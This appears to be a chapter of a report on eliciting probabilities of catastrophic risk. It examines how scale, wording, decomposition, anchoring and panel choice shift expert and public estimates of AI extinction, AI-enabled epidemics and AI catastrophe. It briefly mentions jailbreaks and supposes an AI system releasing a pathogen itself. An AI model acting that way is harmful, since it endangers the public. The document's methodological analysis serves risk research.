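The percentage scale probably explains part of this, because people tend to answer in whole numbers and the smallest one above zero is 1%. Karger suspects that people who give a low percentage often cannot tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

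The list of examples shifts answers in the opposite direction. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything listed, which would make their answer a ranking rather than a probability. Neither median is therefore a reliable measure of what the public believes.

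The follow-up survey also changed both the format and the examples, so how much each contributed is unknown. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested testing two more groups. One would see the same rare events with their probabilities written as percentages, and the other would answer in odds but see only common events, such as the roll of a die.

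As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not tried the odds format on superforecasters or specialists. One of its employees, speaking in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters work easily with probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the public sample was less skilled, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant on the tournament's shorter-range questions. But even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an expert's estimate by a factor of 600.

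### Wording effects among AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys authors from leading AI conferences and journals, collects probabilities as percentages, so the same doubt applies to its results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that a researcher who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also enter 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny probability. The group adds that, as far as it knows, researchers have observed the huge drop only once.

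These answers work well against the claim that 5% is a rounding error, but less well against the possibility that people choose 5% to express "unlikely but serious", without a definite probability in mind. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. AI Impacts uses this result to show that worried researchers do not account for the overall median, but we would also expect it if the scale itself led people to choose 5%. However, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so longer reflection does not seem to lead people towards one in a million.

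AI Impacts also tests its wording by giving each respondent one of three extinction questions at random. The general version asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Another adds a 100-year limit, and a third asks only about such an outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI. In 2023 the median was 5% for the first two versions and 10% for the third. This is incoherent, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. Naming a mechanism seems to have made the outcome easier to believe.

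The doubling of the median overstates the change in opinion. The 2023 paper, which IFLScience quotes, reports that the share of respondents who gave 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4% across the three versions of the question. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, so once that share passes one half, the median jumps from 5% to 10%. A modeller who uses the median as an input would double the risk because about one respondent in ten answered differently. On a separate question about how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity, 38% gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance, a smaller share than for any of the three versions.

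In September 2026 AI Impacts published a new edition of its survey, based on answers from December 2024. It invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and used 1,580 of them in the analysis. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, just over half of respondents (51%) gave 10% or more. A modest shift in answers may therefore again account for much of the doubling in the median.

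Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of timing. In the new edition, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when all occupations could be automated, they gave 2098. A machine that does every task better could do every job, so the two dates should be close. The gap is 56 years, down from more than 69 in 2023, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey do not know why it is so large. A risk model that runs to 2060 would include nearly two decades of very capable AI under the first wording and probably none under the second.

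Critics have also objected that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea of an existential threat, a complaint included in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts answers that half of the respondents were asked about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. It also describes the 5% median as robust across question variants. That is fair with respect to wording, but every variant asked for a percentage, so comparing them cannot show whether that format affected the answers.

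### Splitting an event into parts

People also give a higher total probability to an event when they judge its parts separately. In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave an average of 58%. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their averages added up to 73%.

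Doctors showed the same pattern in a 1995 study. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 hospital doctors a description of a patient and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of discharge, survival for one to ten years, or survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of these had to happen, so the four average probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they came to 164%.

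When a list of causes is incomplete, people tend to underestimate the probability of the missing ones. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, including a branch for "all other problems". With the full diagram, people assigned about 8% of failures to that branch. When the researchers removed several of the named causes, the share should have risen to about 47%, but people assigned it only 14%. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. Risk models that use a catch-all category for unlisted attack routes may therefore underestimate the probability of those routes.

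Most risk models also multiply the probabilities of successive steps, and splitting an event into more steps tends to lower the result. Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. Most preferred a bet that required seven successes in a row, each with a 90% chance, to a bet with a single 50% chance, although the probability of seven in a row is only 48%. People judge a long series of steps by the probability of each one, and so overestimate the chance that all of them will succeed. Multiplying the probabilities avoids that error, but small underestimates at each step compound. Ten steps at 90% give 35%, while ten at 95% give 60%.

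A modeller can therefore raise the estimated risk by listing more routes to the event, or lower it by listing more steps along each route, even if no expert has changed their mind about the danger. One safeguard is to ask experts for the probability of the whole event as well as its parts, then show them any discrepancy. Their reasons for preferring one answer may reveal a missing route or a step that depends on another.

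### How often 90% ranges contain the truth

People usually make their ranges too narrow to protect a model against errors in the best guesses, as ranges are supposed to do. In 1992 Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker reported tests in which managers gave 90% ranges for facts about their own industries. The ranges should have missed the true answer 10% of the time, but they missed it 50% of the time among managers at a petroleum company and 61% of the time in advertising. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey later collected more than 13,000 stock-market forecasts from US finance executives. The actual return fell within the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time.

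Such errors matter a great deal in a simulation. In the invented ransomware model, the 90% range for the annual loss ran from about $9 million to $65 million when the errors were independent. Suppose the 90% ranges for the model's six numbers contain the truth only half the time, as with the petroleum managers. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, each range would have to run from about 0.37 to 2.7 times the stated value to contain the truth 90% of the time. The range for the loss would then be about $2 million to $270 million.

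Training with feedback reduces overconfidence. In early experiments by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, students gave ranges that should have missed the truth 2% of the time. The ranges missed 34% of the time before the students saw their results and 19% afterwards, which is still far too often. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that most of the gain from training came after the first session, and that it carried over only modestly to other kinds of task. A more favourable review by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy describes dramatic measured improvements in a short time.

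Welton Chang and colleagues tested forecasting training in a four-year tournament on real geopolitical events. People randomly assigned to less than an hour of training were 6% to 11% more accurate than people without it. But the training covered events that were neither very rare nor very distant, and practice on such events gives almost no feedback on whether someone can tell a 0.1% probability from a 0.001% one.

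### Anchors inside a risk model

The baseline is the most obvious anchor in a risk model. Suppose an expert in the hacking pilot would have said 50% without seeing the 25% baseline, and that the baseline influences the answer as strongly as the listing price influenced the estate agents. The expert would then say about 40%, and the measured uplift would be 15 percentage points instead of 25. Showing a baseline would therefore make AI's contribution look too small, although an expert who isn't shown one may start from a worse number.

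Sending reviewers a finished estimate also anchors them. Asking "is 30% about right?" invites them to recall reasons why it might be, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number from someone who had not seen the estimate. Reviewers can resist an anchor that conflicts with facts they know, as the cybersecurity expert did with the three falsified estimates, but they have no such basis for resisting when there are no facts about the parameter.

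Panellists also anchor on each other's answers, though how strongly varies. In the hacking pilot, estimates converged within each group. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and specialists in the tournament exchanged arguments for four months, with incentives to share their best ones, but neither side materially changed the other's forecasts. People with settled views seem to resist other people's numbers, whereas a panel estimating an unfamiliar parameter for the first time probably will not. Averaging the panel's second estimates cannot remove an anchor that everyone has seen.

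The answer scale is easy to overlook because every respondent sees the same one. Organisers can replace percentages with odds or give examples of rare events. The public survey shows that such changes move the answers, but not that they make them more accurate. Testing accuracy requires rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from lightning or bee stings. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but the experiment had only a few hundred participants at that stage, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. He suggested that modellers should meanwhile add some uncertainty to any elicited probability to allow for the way it was obtained. For the graduates' estimate of extinction from AI, the added uncertainty would have to span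 the range from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

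## What biosecurity experts estimate and why they disagree

Biosecurity specialists can differ by a factor of 200 or more on the yearly chance that people will cause a deadly epidemic. Some of this gap comes from different beliefs about attackers and laboratories. The rest comes from how organisers worded their questions and chose their panels. A modeller who uses a published estimate therefore needs to know whether it differs from others because of the experts' beliefs or because of how they were chosen and questioned.

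### A Delphi study of the bioweapons threat

In the mid-2010s the US government stopped funding some influenza experiments until it could weigh their risks and benefits. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, argued that such an analysis first required an estimate of how likely biological attacks were. They asked 59 US experts in a two-round Delphi survey, drawing on fields including biology, public health, veterinary medicine, counterterrorism and international security policy.

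The experts estimated the chance of a large-scale biological attack within ten years. Boddie (2015), in *Assessing the Biological Threat*, a presentation to diplomats in Geneva, described the result as "large disagreement among US experts about the threat". The second round may have brought some answers closer together, but it did not produce agreement. The experts were just as divided on whether intelligence agencies would give usable warning of an attack. Their answers were spread across a scale from 5% to 75%, and no more than about 11 of the 59 experts chose any one value.

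The experts agreed more on comparisons. They considered states significantly less likely than terrorists and other non-state groups to use biological weapons, and ranked religious extremists as the most likely users, though not by a significant margin. When Boddie and her colleagues asked whether there was a "red line" for research, 51 of the 59 experts said yes, but few could define it, so a verbal summary of that answer would have overstated how much they agreed.

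### The 2025 survey on AI and epidemics

A decade later, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of how AI might change this threat, published as *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Large language models (LLMs) are the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that probability would change if AI reached each of 13 capability levels by early 2026.

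The median expert put the baseline at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% when experts assumed that AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in virology experiments. Some of the other assumed capabilities raised the median by a similar amount. The superforecasters gave similar estimates to the experts.

The institute also asked about AI that enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make living influenza virus. At 50%, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. They then assumed that AI companies would keep their most capable models closed and block jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and that major economies would require synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. With both sets of safeguards in place, the median fell to 0.4%, so the experts thought the safeguards would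 remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

The experts' median risk estimate was slightly lower for an AI system that lets half of all non-experts make a virus than for one that does well on a virology test, even though the first seems a more direct danger. The difference is small enough to be noise on a panel of 46. Many respondents may also have meant only "noticeably worse" in both cases, without working out how many more attacks each capability would cause.

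The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median, which indicates how far the median might have moved if the institute had recruited different but similar experts. This interval can be narrow even when individual experts' estimates are far apart. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a later survey that gives a better idea of the spread. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists almost the same question, except that an outbreak causing $1 trillion in damage also counted. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

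For an epidemic that kills exactly 100,000 people, those two values imply 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year. If someone who gave the lower value accepted a fivefold increase from AI, their new estimate would be 0.025%, a twelfth of the median baseline. A modeller's choice of expert can therefore affect the risk estimate more than whether AI has the capability at all.

### Why a fivefold rise is not a measured effect

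A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event has happened:

P(epidemic, given capability) = P(epidemic and capability) / P(capability)

One way to picture this is to imagine a thousand versions of the year 2028, keep only those in which AI matched the virologists on the test by early 2026, and count how many contain an epidemic. Compared with the discarded versions, the ones that remain will probably also have AI that advanced faster in other ways, and more people may be using it.

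These other differences could produce the whole fivefold rise. Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid AI progress, with a 2% risk of an epidemic, and a 90% chance of slow progress, with a 0.1% risk. The expert's baseline estimate is then 0.29%. Suppose also that AI would pass the virology test in 70% of the rapid cases and 3% of the slow ones, and that passing has no effect on the risk. On learning that AI has passed, the expert considers rapid progress much more likely and raises the estimate to 1.47%. The estimate rises fivefold even though the expert believes the tested skill causes no epidemics, and withholding that skill from the public would not reduce the risk.

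The formula also limits what a consistent expert can believe. The chance that the capability arrives and an epidemic occurs cannot exceed the total chance of an epidemic. An expert who answers 0.3% overall and 1.5% given the capability must therefore put the chance of the capability arriving by early 2026 at 20% or less. Most participants expected it after 2030. But an AI system reached that level within months of the survey, which made the 0.3% baseline out of date. A consistent expert would then have to raise their estimate to 1.5%, unless the early result made them doubt that the test measured anything dangerous.

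Comparing medians can also mislead, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another. Suppose three experts give baseline estimates of 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%. If the first raises their estimate to 1.5% to account for AI and the other two keep theirs the same, the panel's median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, even though two of the three think AI makes no difference. A modeller who wants the typical effect should calculate the ratio of each expert's estimate with AI to their baseline, then combine the ratios.

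The forecasts could still help a company decide when to look more closely at an AI model, because they record how specialists expect risk to vary with test results. A risk model needs a narrower estimate of how much the risk would change if only the tested capability changed. Organisers can ask for this estimate by telling the experts what to hold fixed.

### Estimates of different events

Older surveys seem to disagree wildly with the 2025 figures. Righetti mentions a 2005 survey by the US senator Richard Lugar in which experts gave a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years. At an Oxford conference on global catastrophes in 2008, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, participants gave a median of 2% for human extinction from an engineered pandemic before 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also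 covered biological risks, and Williams describes those results in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

| Survey | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 2005 | Attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Five years | 50% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Human extinction from an engineered pandemic | To 2100 | 2% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from any pathogen | To 2100 | 1.01% (biorisk experts), 0.012% (superforecasters) |
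| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | The year 2028 | 0.3% |

A risk of 0.3% every year adds up to about 1.5% over five years, far below the 50% in Lugar's survey. But an attack could count in that survey without causing an epidemic, or without involving biology at all, so the same person could consistently give both answers. The two figures from the tournament are the only ones that give different answers to the same question.

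In the survey by Parry and colleagues, "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so experts' estimates depend partly on where they think COVID-19 came from. *Biosafety and Biosecurity* cites a 2024 study in which most experts favoured a natural origin in animals, while roughly 20% thought some other origin more likely than not. Suppose two forecasters estimate the annual risk by counting human-caused epidemics over the past fifty years, and COVID-19 is the only candidate. One who gives an accidental origin an 80% chance counts 0.8 events, or 1.6% a year. One who gives it a 5% chance counts 0.05 events, or 0.1% a year. Their estimates differ sixteenfold before either considers the effect of AI.

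For deliberate attacks, forecasters in the tournament disagreed about which past cases to count. Most counted only events that would have met the question's terms, which gave a base rate of zero for most kinds of attack. Others thought the count should include failed or suspected attempts, or cases in which a group would have used such a weapon if it could have got one. All of these choices are reasonable, but the narrow count measures how often attackers have succeeded with the tools of the past, while the broader ones indicate how many might try with better tools.

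### Who was on the panel

The two groups in the tournament differed by a factor of about 84 on extinction, but only seven biorisk experts answered that question in the final survey. The tournament began with 14 such experts, eight of whom were graduate students. Williams acknowledges that the organisers recruited partly through existential-risk organisations, and that these experts were probably more worried than people at a typical global health conference. The Oxford figure has a similar weakness, because people who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to take them seriously.

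Recruitment may not explain the whole gap. When the organisers asked about particular routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons, the same two groups gave fairly similar answers. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their estimates of the routes with their estimate of the total. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a route that nobody asked about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

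In the 2025 survey, experts and superforecasters gave similar estimates. That panel was larger and included both academic biologists and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. The event they forecast was also nearer in time and less extreme, so we can't tell whether better recruitment or an easier question made the groups' estimates more similar.

A panel's expertise may also cover only part of the question. Of the 46 experts in 2025, 83% reported expertise in biosecurity and 76% in laboratory biology, with most claiming both, and nearly three-quarters had studied a branch of biology or medicine. They were well placed to judge what a novice could do in a laboratory, but estimating how many people want to cause an epidemic takes knowledge of extremist groups, which a biology degree does not provide. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*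 similarly argues that many US threat assessments give too much weight to narrow technical details and too little to social factors. A modeller could ask biologists for the laboratory parameters and terrorism researchers for the number of attempts.

### How much laboratory skill matters

Some disagreement would remain even if all the experts answered the same question. The best-known dispute is over tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing a task and working beside others who can do it, and that is hard to put into words. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, reviewed on the Eukaryote Writes Blog, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses the history of weapons programmes to argue that such skill spreads slowly and that organisations often fail to pass it on. If she is right, a beginner would still be unable to do the work even if an AI system explained everything clearly. *The Reality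 of AI and Biorisk* (2024) adds that information is only one part of the chain, since someone must also physically make and release a biological agent before it can harm anyone.

Other researchers argue that AI already provides knowledge that once required years of training. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to AI performed at or above expert level on biology tasks done on a computer, and interprets this as a sign that expertise can be "externalized" to a general-purpose model. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, the research group Epoch AI argues that the Virology Capabilities Test directly targets the relevant tacit knowledge. An AI system that can identify a fault in an experiment might do some of the work of an experienced colleague.

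Neither kind of evidence tests laboratory work directly. A written test can show that an AI system can identify what an experienced virologist would notice, but a beginner must still describe the problem accurately and carry out the advice. A laboratory trial with AI systems from mid-2025 found no significant benefit for beginners, which supports the sceptics' view of systems of that generation.

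The survey by Parry and colleagues shows how much this dispute affects estimates of the overall risk. It asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial with newer AI systems. Their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. A tenfold increase in success raised the estimated risk only about fourfold.

This makes sense if much of the risk does not come from novices. Suppose 0.19 percentage points of the baseline come from accidents, states and trained scientists, and the remaining 0.11 points rise in proportion to novices' success rate. The total would then be 0.74% at a 25% success rate and 1.29% at 50%, very close to the panel's answers. This breakdown would explain why people who disagree sharply about laboratory skill can give similar totals, though the forecasters did not provide it and other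 beliefs would produce the same medians. When the forecasters learned the real trial's result, which most had expected to be more favourable to AI, 30 of the 65 who responded left their outbreak estimate unchanged.

The experts' estimates moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's forecasts. They saw both at once, so the range could have narrowed because of the result itself or because they adjusted towards the group.

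### Who would try, and what past programmes show

Several forecasters in the tournament gave reasons to doubt that many people would attempt a biological attack: a contagious pathogen is hard to aim, costly to develop and liable to harm the attacker's own side, while guns and bombs have none of these drawbacks. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* criticises US policymakers for portraying mass-casualty bioterrorism as imminent without analysing who the attackers would be or what they would want.

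Suk, Zmorzynska and colleagues (2011), in *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion*, reply that some terrorist organisations do appear to intend to exploit people's fear of infectious disease. Being unable to aim a biological weapon is no drawback for a group that wants to kill indiscriminately. Some forecasters also thought that a state without nuclear weapons might value a biological one as a deterrent. The two sides can agree that almost everyone would reject such a weapon and still differ greatly on the risk, because the estimate depends on the size of the tiny minority who would not. If one person in ten million would try, rather than one in a billion, there would be a hundred times as many attempts, and no survey of the public could tell those two rates apart.

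People on both sides also cite the same history. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued in 2010 that biological weapons are hard to make and spread, citing state programmes and the failures of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to develop them. It gave little weight to the 2001 anthrax letters as evidence of what terrorists could do, because the anthrax appears to have come from a US biodefence laboratory with resources far beyond any terrorist's.

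But the anthrax case also suggests that someone with access to such a laboratory was willing to attack, so skill and intent can come together. Aum Shinrikyo had the intent but lacked the ability. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argues that language models could have helped earlier efforts of this kind succeed, but accepts that the risks it describes are still largely speculative. Past failures are good evidence that the task was hard with the help then available. They are weaker evidence about the risk once the help improves. A forecaster has to judge which obstacles AI would remove, since advice might have corrected a scientific mistake but would not have fixed a badly run organisation.

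The historical record also differs by type of attacker. For state attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, forecasters in the tournament usually started from a base rate above zero, because they counted Japan's use of biological weapons against China during the Second World War. They had no such case for non-state groups. The experts in Boddie's study nevertheless thought states were less likely than non-state groups to use biological weapons. They may have believed that states now have more to lose, or that advances in biotechnology before AI had helped small groups more.

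### How well defences would work

Optimists in the tournament argued that vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance have already made mass deaths from infection less likely, and that vaccines will arrive faster in future. Others expected new technology to favour attackers, because creating a dangerous pathogen may be easier than defending a population against it. Both groups could cite real advances in biology, so they disagree largely about whether a vaccine can reach enough people before an engineered disease does.

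The baseline risk also depends on institutions that governments can close. Participants in a 2026 workshop held by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) discussed the dismantling of US biodefence bodies, including the White House coordinating office, and the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization. The workshop summary (CGSR, 2026) reports that many experts consider the United States more vulnerable to biological threats than ever before. The experts surveyed in late 2024 and early 2025 could not have accounted for most of these changes, so their 0.3% baseline may be too low for reasons unrelated to AI.

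Their estimate of the risk with safeguards has a different limit, because the institute told them to assume that the measures were in force. A modeller also needs to know how likely that is. If the chance is 50%, the panel's medians of 0.4% with the safeguards and 1.25% without them give a risk of about 0.8%, twice the estimate that assumes the safeguards are in place.

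## What AI experts estimate and why panels differ

Two large panels published estimates in mid-2026 that look impossible to reconcile. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. One of the risks it covered was dangerous capabilities, meaning AI systems that are good at things like deception, hacking or weapons design. The experts' mean probability that these would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5%.

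The other panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), consists of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In its survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). An estimate that assumes neither pace should lie between the two. The Delphi figure is therefore at least 20 times higher than LEAP's, and could be more than 250 times higher.

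### What each panel counted

In the Delphi study, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Harm in any of ten areas could count as catastrophic, including more than a million deaths, a financial loss above $100 billion, a global loss of privacy or a worldwide collapse of democracy. In LEAP's question, only deaths count, and more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period, about 800 million people, have to die by the end of it.

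News reports can blur this distinction. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions", and gives the full definition only further down. The experts never estimated the probability of a million deaths on its own, but a modeller who took the opening literally might wrongly multiply 21.5% by a million deaths and get 215,000 expected deaths.

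The definition also matters for policy. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Saeri and colleagues support this claim by citing dam-safety guidelines, which are meant to protect people. It is not obvious that the same limit should apply to a $100 billion loss spread across the world economy.

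Some experts also counted harm that builds up gradually. One attributed between 1,000 and 100,000 extra casualties in the war in Ukraine to AI-enhanced drones and classed this as severe harm, the level just below catastrophic. Financial losses can also build up. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and five years at that rate would come to nearly $105 billion. Much of that crime involves no AI, but an expert could reasonably predict a $100 billion loss without expecting any single disaster.

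The answer scale may have raised the estimates too. Someone with no idea how to divide 100 points among five levels might give 20 to each, which is close to the panel's 21.5%. The experts put more weight on the upper levels than an even split would, so they were not simply doing this. But the panel gave all 24 risks in the study, including AI systems that work less well for some social groups, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even when assuming sensible precautions. Some experts may just have been reluctant to leave a level empty. The scale also has a gap between severe financial losses, which stop at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones, which start at $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion loss had to round it up or down.

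Finally, Saeri and colleagues report means, while LEAP reports medians. If 30 out of 100 experts answered 60% and the other 70 answered 5%, the mean would be 21.5% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues say their experts disagreed sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes were, so the panel's median may be well below its mean. They have published the data, so a modeller can check this.

### A closer comparison

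LEAP also asked about a milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% probability. If such an event does happen, the experts saw a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives 0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

LEAP's estimate of 16% is close to the Delphi result. The Delphi experts' mean was 21.5% when they assumed that governments and companies take no new precautions specific to AI, and 12% when they assumed "pragmatic" and cost-effective precautions. LEAP's question included neither assumption, and its estimate lies between the two.

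| Panel | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2025 to 2030 | 21.5% without new precautions, 12% with them (means) |
| LEAP | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, from any AI-driven event | By 2031 | About 16% (product of two medians) |
| LEAP | Death of more than 10% of humanity, caused by AI | By 2030 | 0.08% with slow progress, 1% with rapid progress (medians) |

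The 16% is only indicative because, as in the biosecurity surveys, the two medians may come from different experts. Suppose three experts give the event a 20%, 62% and 90% chance by 2050, and their timing answers are 10%, 25% and 60% in some order. The product of the medians is 15.5% whatever the order. But if the experts' timing answers are 25%, 10% and 60% respectively, their own probabilities for 2031 are 5%, 6% and 54%, with a median of 6%. If the answers are 10%, 60% and 25%, the probabilities are 2%, 37% and 23%, with a median of 23%. The experts may also have allowed for events after 2050 when they answered the timing question, in which case the modeller should multiply by the probability that the event ever happens, which is higher than 62%.

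The two events also differ. An accident that killed 50 people would count for LEAP, but it would be two levels below catastrophic on the Delphi scale. But LEAP's question covers AI-driven events of every kind, while the 21.5% covers only one of 24 risks. The Delphi experts gave 18 of those risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the results this way, because they did not ask for a total and the outcomes are probably correlated. Even so, the total chance cannot be lower than 21.5%, so the Delphi panel is probably somewhat more worried than the LEAP panel even about comparable events.

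LEAP's answers show how much the definition matters. In a single survey, the same experts gave roughly 16% for the milder event by 2031 and no more than 1% for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2030. This is better evidence than any comparison between panels, because neither recruitment nor the organisers' methods can explain the difference. Saeri and colleagues also cite the stricter definition to explain why earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

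### Slow and rapid progress

For the death of more than 10% of humanity, LEAP's median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The estimated risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario over the longer periods, and more than twelve times as high up to 2030. Like the forecasts about AI and epidemics, these estimates are conditional on the scenario and do not isolate the effect of speed.

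A modeller also needs a probability for each scenario. Ignoring anything in between, if rapid progress has a 20% chance and slow progress 80%, the risk by 2100 is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% brings the risk to 6.8%. In their written reasons, the forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but some expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The probability of such a response may be worth estimating separately.

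In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was roughly 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a large share argued that AI was becoming involved in every other danger, so a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. If they are right, a modeller who adds AI risk to separate estimates for pandemics and nuclear war will count some catastrophes twice.

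### The same question, different answers

Superforecasters in the LEAP survey gave the milder event a 70% chance by 2050, slightly more than the experts did and twice the general public's 35%. They evidently accept that AI can do serious damage, and they have disagreed with specialists mainly about extinction and other extreme outcomes.

Experts and superforecasters had already given different answers to identical questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 20% chance that some catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the experts' figure was about 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. Saeri and colleagues mention only the 3% in their introduction, leaving out the superforecasters'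 estimate, which was about eight times lower.

The gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk tended to do the same for biological and nuclear risks, which suggests that a general sense of how fragile the world is affects all three. Yet the participants most and least worried about AI agreed to a surprising extent on 45 questions about the nearer future, so what someone expected AI to do over the next few years revealed little about whether they expected it to kill everyone.

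Persuasion may have failed partly because of how the tournament worked. Participants argued in written comment threads, and one recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted calls in which people could examine each other's assumptions. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists, and 11 concerned participants, all specialists. Over eight weeks they read background material, wrote forecasts, and discussed them online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

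Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The median estimate was 0.10% among sceptics and 25% among concerned participants at the start, and 0.12% and 20% at the end. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused the changes.

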